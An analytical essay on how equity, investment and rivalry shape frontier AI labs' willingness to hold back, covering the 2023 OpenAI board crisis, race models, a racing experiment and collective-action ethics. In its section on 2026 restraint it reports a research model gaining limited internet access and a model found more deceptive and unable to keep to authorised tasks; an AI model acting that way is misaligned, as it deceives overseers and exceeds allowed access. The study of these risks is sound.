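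Altman returned late on Tuesday, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reports that the share sale was back on track and that the buyers planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, perhaps more. If current employees had sold all of that $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. The true average was probably lower, because former employees and other investors could sell too.

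People were clearly thinking about money. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) wrote that the share sale would almost certainly not happen without Altman, and had heard that one of the venture capital firms helped draft the open letter. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reports that an employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. In a 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers rejected the suggestion that staff had acted for money.

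Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said on The TED AI Show in 2024 that employees had heard that either Altman would return with a new board of his choosing or the company would collapse. She said some wanted the money from the share sale, while others loved their team, needed their job or cared about the work. She also said some were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics.

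Staff also faced social pressure to sign, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, has described. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #8* that a large portion of those who didn't sign had left within about six months. Only about 23 people didn't sign, though, and some of those who left may have done so because they disliked the company's direction. The board also made it easy to side with Altman by never giving staff a clear explanation for firing him.

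The signatures don't show which of these motives led people to sign. With 97 percent of the workforce signing, the list must include both people with millions in shares and people with almost none. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to fire Altman on Friday and signed the letter on Monday. As a co-founder, he presumably had a lot to lose on both days, so his stake alone can't explain why he changed his mind.

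The crisis was more complicated than a contest between safety and profit. Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In remarks reported by Fortune (2024), she recalled that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. But a law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development.

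The episode still matters for restraint because it showed how little a board can do against its own staff. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they couldn't run a company whose employees were threatening to leave. A board that stopped a dangerous model could face the same threat if the decision put a share sale at risk. It would be in a stronger position if it explained its decision and if some employees agreed with it.

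### Alarm and restraint in 2026

Large financial stakes don't reliably silence people, even in labs full of millionaires. *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Many employees at both companies no longer believed that their strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether.

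The article appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, when its staff still couldn't sell most of their stock, so many of the worried employees probably had a lot to lose. But the sources were anonymous, as would be expected if speaking openly could hurt them. They also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

Some staff have issued public warnings under their own names. In September, the head of alignment research at Anthropic, whose team works on making models behave as intended, wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. His boss, Amodei, had already made a similar point in an essay, so the post did not risk a conflict between them.

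OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks in August. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

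An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases further. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even when this was costly, and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

These decisions show that labs with rich employees sometimes hold back. They are less useful for judging how much personal stakes weaken restraint, because holding back required little sacrifice. The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A deceptive model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product, so profit alone might have justified shelving it. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and passed every commercial check, but that the safety team wanted to hold back for a year.

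### When equity encourages caution

Equity can also make people more careful, since a disaster could destroy the company and the value of their shares. An employee with most of her wealth in one lab has more reason to fear this than an investor with small stakes in many companies.

A reputation for caution can even be profitable. Mills notes that Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, but its app then reached the top of the American download charts. She says it isn't clear whether such choices cost the company money overall.

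This protection works only for harms that fall on the company. Suppose that releasing a model early gains *G* if all goes well and loses *L* if it causes a disaster. Someone who wants the best average result should release it only if the probability of disaster is below

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose early release would add $30 billion to the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a disaster would make its shares worthless and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of disaster under these invented numbers.

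| What the decision takes into account | Highest acceptable risk of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Shareholders' gains and losses only | 2.0 percent |
| The same, plus $10 trillion of harm to outsiders | 0.26 percent |
| The same, plus $100 billion of benefit to outsiders from having the model sooner | 1.1 percent |

Shareholders would accept almost eight times as much risk as someone who also counted the harm to outsiders. The gap narrows if customers gain a lot from having the model sooner, which is why people who expect great benefits from AI worry less about the gap. But the gap grows with the size of the disaster. If the harm to outsiders were $1,000 trillion, the risk acceptable to someone who counted that harm would fall to 0.013 percent, while shareholders would still accept 2 percent, because they can't lose more than everything they own.

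Employees would lose their lives as well as their shares in a disaster that killed everyone. That gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they would have that reason even without equity. Each employee would still be weighing her gains against the deaths of a few people she loves, even though the decision affects billions of people.

Some kinds of equity, such as stock options, protect even less. A recruit with options to buy shares at $83 gets nothing from them if the price is below $83 when they expire, whether it is $60 or zero, but she gains from every dollar above $83. She may therefore prefer a gamble that an ordinary shareholder would refuse.

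### What nobody has measured

No published study compares how employees with and without equity judge the risks of the same model. A lab could run one by giving the same test results to staff with large stakes, staff who have sold most of theirs, and outside experts who own no equity. Each would estimate the probability of specific problems within six months, and researchers could later check whose estimates were most accurate. This would not fully separate bias from selection, because people who sell early may already have been more worried. Asking the same people before and after they sell would help.

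Comparing resignations before and after a vesting date is a cleaner way to measure lock-in. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests, and nothing else about the job has to change on that date. If many more people resign in the seventh month than in the fifth, equity was probably keeping them there. The labs have records of resignations but haven't published them. The records would also need to include people's reasons for leaving, because only some of those who wait for their shares are worried about safety.

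## How movement of people and money intensifies rivalry between labs

Some people who leave a frontier lab retire or go into safety work, but others start a competing company, and their former employer's investors may fund it. A lab that has fallen behind can also hire from the one in front. Starting, funding or joining a rival can make sense for the person involved, and it can also make the contest between labs closer.

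### New labs

More than 40 new research-led labs have together raised over $40 billion, according to Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab*. The venture capital firm has invested in several of these labs, so it has an interest in making them look important. The firm traces the wave to June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion within four months, and less than a year later investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had published no plan for a product.

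Such sums are now common. In March 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, raised $1.03 billion for a company less than three months old (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). In April, David Silver, a former Google DeepMind scientist, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. By September, three more former DeepMind researchers were seeking up to $700 million for Emulate, founded the month before (Dina, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, 2026).

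Discovery Loop is the newest large example. Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers founded it in August 2026 to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the lab had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff, or about $28 million per person. Thousands of people applied within a day of its launch. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the investors, even though Google lost four of its best-known engineers to the lab.

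Few senior people have moved, considering how much money has. Radical Ventures reports that DeepMind has produced more than 40 founders of new labs, more than the other frontier labs combined. In November 2026, FutureSearch, which uses AI to make forecasts, looked for senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind at six new labs. It confirmed two at Safe Superintelligence, five to nine at Thinking Machines, four at Discovery Loop, four or five at Ineffable Intelligence, and a couple each at Reflection and LeCun's company. The total is about 20, though the count was automated and misses anyone whose old job title isn't public. Noncompete agreements lasting six to twelve months delay some moves.

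None of these companies has become a front-runner so far. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The new labs pursuing general intelligence have raised only about $15 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for the frontier labs. Many of the founders are also betting on different methods, such as world models, which learn to simulate the physical world. Radical Ventures itself expects most of the new labs never to reach the frontier, and larger companies will probably absorb some of the teams.

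New labs can still pressure the leaders by bidding for their staff and for scarce chips. FutureSearch lowered its forecasts of senior hires partly because frontier labs were paying so much to keep people. A researcher who is given more equity to stay also has more to lose if a rival overtakes her lab.

### Investors who back both sides

At least 95 investors have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a PitchBook tally reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in September. They include Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter. Venture firms used to pick one company in a new field because they regarded funding its direct competitor as a conflict of interest. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reports that in February, Sequoia and Altimeter were both expected to join an Anthropic funding round of more than $20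 billion, although Sequoia had backed OpenAI since 2021 and Altimeter had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever.

An investor who can't tell which lab will win has good reason to buy shares in both. But if most investors do so, a lab that pulls ahead can't expect its rival to run short of money. Under the old custom of backing only one competitor, some of the 95 investors would have chosen one lab and left the other to find new backers, which it might well have done, given how much other money was available.

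Shared ownership could also soften the rivalry. Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of each of two labs, and one rushes out a model that takes $10 billion of value from the other. The fund gains $100 million on one holding and loses $100 million on the other, but it also bears part of any extra risk the rush created, so it would have done better if both labs had taken their time. Google is in a similar position on a larger scale, since it competes with Anthropic and owns over an eighth of it. But no public evidence shows that shared investors have tried to slow either company down.

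### Why a thin lead matters

The leading labs' best models perform about equally well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes them as "nearly indistinguishable", and Benaich notes that Anthropic leads one widely used ranking while Google leads another. Staff who change employers probably help keep the labs close by taking know-how with them, but nobody has measured how much. The labs also read the same published research and buy similar chips.

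A lab with a small lead has less time to test its models before a rival catches up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this idea.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' safety levels don't directly affect the outcome.

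A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose teams A and B have μ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If A cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and a win is worth 0.5, so it gains 0.005. But A wins half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain from cutting safety would be larger than the loss at any higher safety level and smaller at any lower one, so neither team has a reason to move from 0.5.

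Suppose that A's capability is 0.7 and B's is 0.4. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that number. A picks 0.35 and wins, with a 65 percent chance of disaster. If both teams know both numbers, A cuts safety just enough to ensure B can't overtake it. It picks 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.4 and raises the chance of disaster to 70 percent. B has no reason to match that score, because it would have to abandon all precautions, and winning that way would make disaster certain.

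When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose B hires some of A's best people, so that A's capability falls to 0.6 and B's rises to 0.5, leaving their total unchanged. A's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, its safety level drops to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 90 percent.

Enmity matters just as much. With the original lead of 0.3 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, A would choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 percent. An engineer whose savings are all in one lab's shares has a financial reason to want only that lab to succeed. An investor with equal stakes in both labs has almost no financial reason to favor either. So paying employees in equity probably raises enmity, while investors holding stakes in rival labs may lower it.

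### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

The table shows the model's average chance of disaster, in percent, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A high μ means ability matters more than risk-taking in winning the race.

| Conditions | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 2 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
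| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 5 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 2 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Each team in a crowded field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks that would make a win more dangerous. With more teams, the top two are also likely to be closer in capability. But when capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams makes disaster less likely, as the last two rows show. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

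In the model, knowledge of capabilities never makes the race safer than complete ignorance. Once labs know their own capabilities, also learning their rivals' can increase or reduce the danger. It increases the danger when μ is 5, because a strong leader that sees a close rival takes fewer precautions. It reduces the danger when μ is 1 and enmity is moderate, because a leader that sees it is well ahead can be more careful. Staff who change labs spread this knowledge even if they reveal no technical secrets. The model therefore gives no general reason to prefer secrecy, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder for labs to build trust.

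These percentages are not forecasts for real labs, because nobody knows the values of μ or *e*, and the model assumes that every team has the same enmity, that there is only one race, and that a careful team is always slower. One commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that developers need at least some safety for a system to work in practice. Few customers are likely to choose an AI system that deletes their files. The objection applies better to faults that customers notice than to dangers that appear only once a system is very powerful.

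A race can also be good for the people in it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied developers who copy whichever strategy pays best. A careless developer moves *v* times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. If the prize is large and close, two careless developers do better than two careful ones when

*v*(1 − *p*) > 1,

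because they finish *v* times sooner and keep the prize with probability 1 − *p*. But careless development spreads whenever

3*v*(1 − *p*) > 1,

which is a weaker condition, because a careless developer also takes the whole prize from any careful rival.

If *v* is 1.5, the first condition holds when the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, and the second when it is below 78 percent. Below 33 percent, speed is better for all the racers. Between 33 and 78 percent, carelessness wins even though all the racers would be better off being careful. Above 78 percent, careful development wins without any regulation. When the final prize is very distant, steady earnings along the way matter more, and careful developers often do well. Han and colleagues find that developers in some of these long races would gain from taking more risks. These results include only the racers' own gains and losses, so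 a race that suits every developer could still be dangerous for everyone else.

### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival companies in a race like this. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more right away. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or each player got 50 if they tied.

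A winner who had made Unsafe moves could lose all their earnings. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players who tied for first place faced the same risk, but losers did not.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. Players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk would help predict these choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players behaved almost identically at both risk levels, although with a speed advantage of 1.5, the 2019 model places 60 percent in the dilemma and predicts that careful players win at 90 percent.

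The rules of the game may explain this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other does the same, each can expect 59 units. If the other chooses Unsafe once, she finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe round in nine creates only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so she can expect about 99 units. A small lead was worth so much that a higher maximum risk did little to deter players from seeking one.

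The researchers added the 10 percent group after the first results surprised them. Players in this group seem to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often than players in the other groups, although one figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, using comparisons the researchers had not planned in advance. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, depending on which other factors the analysis took into account. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a safe move would choose it 65 to 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one.

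The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one in front was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest she was slightly more likely to choose it again if she was in front.

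The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, at least in a short game. It doesn't show that competition causes recklessness, because there was no comparison group of players without rivals. A player who had a setback also lost only her own earnings, whereas the worst accidents at an AI lab would mostly harm outsiders. And the participants were not lab staff. Engineers with fortunes at stake, colleagues to argue with and regulators watching might be more careful or less.

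### A race to the top, or one more racer?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a competitor, but they argue that a careful lab at the frontier can make the others more careful. Dario Amodei calls this a race to the top. Such a lab can win recruits with practices that rivals then copy, and having some of the best models gives it more influence over what governments and other companies regard as normal.

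There is some evidence that labs copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Labs can also follow each other in weakening safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

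Critics reply that a careful lab is still another competitor. It buys chips, hires researchers and releases models that its rivals feel they have to beat. It may also inspire imitators. Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic the "existence proofs" that venture capitalists cite when they invest in new labs, and says the best outcome for such a lab is to follow "the Anthropic playbook". Radical Ventures is itself an investor, so it is well placed to know what persuades other investors. If it is right, Anthropic's commercial success supports the critics' case, whatever its safety practices have done for the industry.

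The race model helps explain why a careful lab has trouble staying careful. Suppose a third team joins the two ignorant teams in the first example and insists on complete safety, while the others stay at a safety level of 0.5. To win, it has to be more capable than both of them by at least 0.5, which happens about 4 percent of the time. So it can reduce the danger only if it is far ahead or the others copy it, and its presence may make them less careful.

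In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Its revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also cited the slow progress of government regulation. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

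If Anthropic was right about its rivals, a pause would have set it back a lot and might have achieved little. But its reasoning weakens the case for a race to the top. A pause commitment matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when Anthropic concluded it could no longer keep one. Labs seem willing to copy safety measures that are fairly easy to adopt, such as testing models and publishing policies, but no major competitor matched the pause commitment, which could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier.

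Money could also have influenced the decision, since Anthropic was raising more than $20 billion that same month and investors might have disliked a pause. The timing alone doesn't show that it did. Benaich notes that Amodei has since called for slower gains in capabilities and for international coordination. That fits his argument that a pause works only if everyone takes part, though making such a call would set Anthropic back much less than stopping alone.

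### Competition between states

Some people think governments set the pace of frontier development, rather than ambitious engineers or investors. They argue that the first country to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could dominate the world, so neither the United States nor China can risk slowing down. By this reasoning, an engineer who refused to join an American lab would only help China.

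In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. That same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race partly for the sake of safety. He reasoned that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its systems safe, and could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This agrees with the Armstrong model, in which a leader with a large enough lead takes every precaution.

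Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that Aschenbrenner's argument works in practice. He assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war and would then use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead that way. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public actions. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. But Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

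Private companies are also spending much more than governments have promised. Benaich reports that four large American technology companies plan about $733 billion of capital spending in 2026, while pledges from a selection of national AI programmes total $138 billion. The two figures measure different things, and some of the pledges will take years to become working computers. Still, governments would have to do far more before they were paying for most of the acceleration. The three leading labs are also all American, so they would keep competing with one another even if China dropped out.

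Fear of China probably matters more as a reason not to regulate. The Trump administration and other critics of regulation often warn that rules would make the United States lose its lead. Investors can then fund faster development while officials, worried about China, decline to slow it down.

The two causes also overlap because much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, according to Rendall and colleagues. They compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Executives who own shares in a lab benefit if officials believe the lab must not slow down. The executives may believe it too, and the threat could be real even if they profit from describing it.

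Governments can intervene quickly when they want to. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users to comply, and announced on 1 July that it had restored access. The order restricted who could use the models, but it suggests the government could also make a frontier lab slow down if it were less worried about falling behind.

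## When individual choices add up to a collective action problem

Models of the race between companies treat each lab as one player. But the people who might work at these labs are also in a game, with thousands of players, and none of them has much effect alone. In the two-researcher example, each researcher noticeably harmed herself by entering. With thousands of entrants, each person's entry does almost no harm to that person, and most of the harm may fall on people who never had a choice.

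### The game with many players

Suppose *N* people can each enter frontier AI or stay out. Entering brings a private gain *G*. It also slightly raises the risk that AI kills everyone, and *c* is what this extra risk costs one person, in money. If *m* other people enter, the results are:

entering: *G* − (*m* + 1)*c*

staying out: −*mc*

The difference is *G* − *c*, whatever the others do. A person who cares only about herself therefore enters whenever *G* is greater than *c*.

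If all *N* people enter, each ends up with *G* − *Nc*. They would all have been better off staying out if *G* is less than *Nc*. The entrants therefore face a true collective action problem when

*c* < *G* < *Nc*.

If *G* is greater than *Nc*, the entrants are still better off after everyone has joined. Their choices may do great harm to outsiders, but this harm is an externality, and the entrants have no selfish reason to regret it. Askell and colleagues make the same distinction for companies, where competition that harms the public is a collective action problem for the producers only if they also end up worse off.

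### An example with 2,000 entrants

Suppose there are 2,000 potential entrants, each one who enters raises everyone's risk of death by one in a million, and each person values her life at $12 million. These numbers are illustrative. The risk figure would be about right if an extra researcher brings dangerous AI forward by 26 minutes, as estimated earlier, and a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points.

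Entering costs the entrant $12 in risk to her own life. If all 2,000 people enter, they add a total risk of 0.2 percent, which costs each of them $24,000. If each also makes a lasting gain of $1 million, each is still $976,000 better off than if nobody had entered.

Outsiders face the same added risk and gain nothing from the entrants' pay. In a world of eight billion people, each entry causes 8,000 deaths on average. At $12 million per life, the loss is $96 billion, compared with a private gain of $1 million. Even if outsiders valued their lives at a hundredth of that amount, the loss would be $960 million. In this version of the example, entry imposes an enormous externality on outsiders without creating a dilemma for the entrants.

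That changes if the gain is mostly positional. Suppose part of the $1 million only helps an entrant outbid other entrants for, say, the same few houses in San Francisco. Entering is still worth $1 million to each person, because anyone who stays out falls behind. But if everyone enters, that part of the gain cancels out.

| Part of the $1 million that cancels out | Part that lasts | Each entrant's result if all enter |
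| --- | --- | --- |
| none | $1,000,000 | $976,000 gain |
| 50 percent | $500,000 | $476,000 gain |
| 97.6 percent | $24,000 | zero |
| 99 percent | $10,000 | $14,000 loss |

With these numbers, the entrants end up worse off only if almost all of the gain cancels out. That seems unlikely, since the value of wealth from a lab job depends only partly on having more than other people.

Whether the rush is a collective action problem also depends on whom the entrants are trying to outrank. In Maresca's savings race, every household takes part, so their efforts cancel out. But only a few people can get jobs at frontier labs. An engineer who joins one to avoid a permanent underclass moves ahead of billions of people who can't follow her, and she stays ahead even if the other 1,999 enter too. Her move lowers the outsiders' rank, so the fear of an underclass can make the rush worse for them without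 turning it into a dilemma for those who get in.

A larger risk could create a dilemma even if the whole gain lasts. If the entrants together raise the chance that everyone dies by more than about 8.3 percentage points, they all end up worse off, because the added risk costs each of them more than the $1 million she gains. This threshold is the same for any number of entrants. If the rush adds 10 percentage points, each entrant bears a cost of $1.2 million, and her own entry accounts for only $600 of it.

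The true threshold is probably lower. Values like $12 million usually come from how much money people accept for taking small risks, and most people would want far more than $1.2 million to accept a 10 percent chance of dying. Many entrants also have families. If an engineer values the lives of her husband and two children as much as her own, the threshold falls to about 2.1 percent.

### Thousands of staff or a few hundred researchers?

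Entrants may fail to hold back even when they would all be better off if everyone did. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups of self-interested people usually fail to act on their common interest, even if they all agree about what it is. Each member bears the full cost of her own contribution but gets only a small part of the benefit. In the example, someone who stays out gives up $1 million and provides the 2,000 people with a total benefit of $24,000, of which she gets $12. Large groups are also harder and more expensive to organise.

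Olson sorts groups by what their members have reason to do. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the shared benefit that she would provide it even if nobody else helped. In the example, that member would have to be someone whose own entry added more than 8.3 percentage points to the risk. A founder might believe her entry does that, but hardly any employee could. In an "intermediate" group, nobody would act alone, but members notice whether others contribute and can respond. In a "latent" group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody has a reason to react.

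Most lab staff belong to a latent group. If one of several thousand engineers turns down a job, the other labs probably won't hear about it. The most prominent researchers are closer to an intermediate group, since rival labs quickly learn when one of these researchers moves.

Suppose that 200 prominent researchers account for half of the added risk. With the original numbers, an agreement among them to stay out would reduce the risk by an amount worth $12,000 to each of them, but it would cost each of them $1 million. They might be able to coordinate, but they would have no selfish reason to. If the rush instead added 20 percentage points to the risk, they would account for 10 of those points, and avoiding them would be worth $1.2 million to each researcher. The agreement would then be in their interest even if everyone else carried on, provided that the labs couldn't replace them with people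 who were nearly as good.

Each of the 200 would still prefer the other 199 to stay out while she joined. One answer is a pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs. Olson points out that any member can then demand a bribe to sign, and if several do this, the agreement will probably fail. Repeated dealings help, because people can respond when someone breaks a promise. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would leave less time for this, making the situation more like a game that people play only once.

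Olson's solution for latent groups is a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether a person contributes. Frontier labs already offer a powerful one against restraint, since only people who join get the equity. But the OpenAI staff letter demanding Altman's return shows that several hundred people can organise within days, at least when many of them have money at stake in the same outcome. Congleton (2015) argues in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* that politics, technology and culture, as well as group size, affect which groups manage to act.

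The largest latent group is everyone outside the labs. Compensating all 2,000 entrants for staying out together would cost about $1.95 billion, or 24 cents for each person on Earth. That is a tiny price for removing a 0.2 percent risk of death. But no individual has a reason to contribute her 24 cents, and an offer to pay people not to join AI labs would attract many applicants who never planned to join one.

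### Can one person make a difference?

A one-in-a-million risk can still be too large for an engineer to ignore. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) lists ignoring such small chances as one of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". He grants that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But a nuclear engineer should worry about the same chance of killing a million people. She should also worry if a reactor has many parts that each have that chance of failing every day, because the chances add up. Both points apply to the example, where each entry endangers billions of people and 2,000 people enter.

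Very little concern for others would change the engineer's decision. If she gave a stranger's life one hundred-thousandth of the weight she gives her own, the expected harm to strangers would count for $960,000, nearly as much as her gain. Many people who join AI labs care far more about strangers than that. They presumably think the risk is lower, expect someone else to take the job, believe their work makes AI safer, or haven't calculated the expected harm.

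Replaceability is a better excuse than the smallness of the risk. In one of Parfit's cases, four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. If four people are already going, a fifth should save ten other people elsewhere, because that is where she would make a difference, even though joining the four would give her an equal share of the credit for the hundred. By this standard, an engineer isn't answerable for a 2,000th of the harm if the lab would have done as much harm without her.

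But sometimes no individual makes a difference, although the group does. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He took this back in *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, where he said that we never need to appeal to what a group does together.

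In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why someone whose act changes nothing should count as part of the harmful group. One possible answer is the philosopher Christopher Kutz's view that people share responsibility for a joint project if they intend to do their part in it. This fits the staff of an AI lab, who intend to build a model together, better than it fits motorists, who have no common project of warming the climate. Nefsky replies that sharing responsibility for an outcome doesn't prove that a person should have acted differently. If two friends have a picnic and one of them spreads the blanket over a flower bed, the other may owe the gardener an apology without having done anything wrong.

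*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) tries to solve the problem without appealing to groups. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect, but a customer who doesn't know how many people will buy that day has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 birds, so on average she is responsible for one. Similarly, if a lab started a new project only when it had hired another 50 researchers, each recruit would have a 1 in 50 chance of triggering a project. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends this view and adds that it hardly matters whether every act has a tiny effect or a few acts have large ones, because the expected harm is much the same.

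Kagan allows an exception for people who know that their act will change nothing. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this exception covers many real cases. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The man would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. One more customer has almost no chance of pushing sales past 18,000, so her expected effect on production is close to zero, far below the average of one shirt per purchase.

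An AI lab can have a similar buffer. If a lab has more ideas than it can test until a new data centre opens, one more researcher may not help it finish its next model sooner, and she may know that. But labs that keep doubling their staff apparently don't believe they have many more people than they need. Most recruits also can't know how close the lab is to a point where one more person would matter, so Kagan's reasoning fits their situation better than Budolfson's.

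*Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, by Nefsky, discusses another of Budolfson's arguments, which is about timing. If one motorist stays at home, the world still crosses the same dangerous level of emissions an instant later, because billions of other people keep emitting. An engineer could likewise say that dangerous AI would arrive 26 minutes later without her. The delay would help only if something else happened in those minutes, such as researchers discovering a safety method or a legislature passing a law. That is very unlikely, but a one-in-a-million risk is very small too. The argument explains why each person's effect is tiny, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

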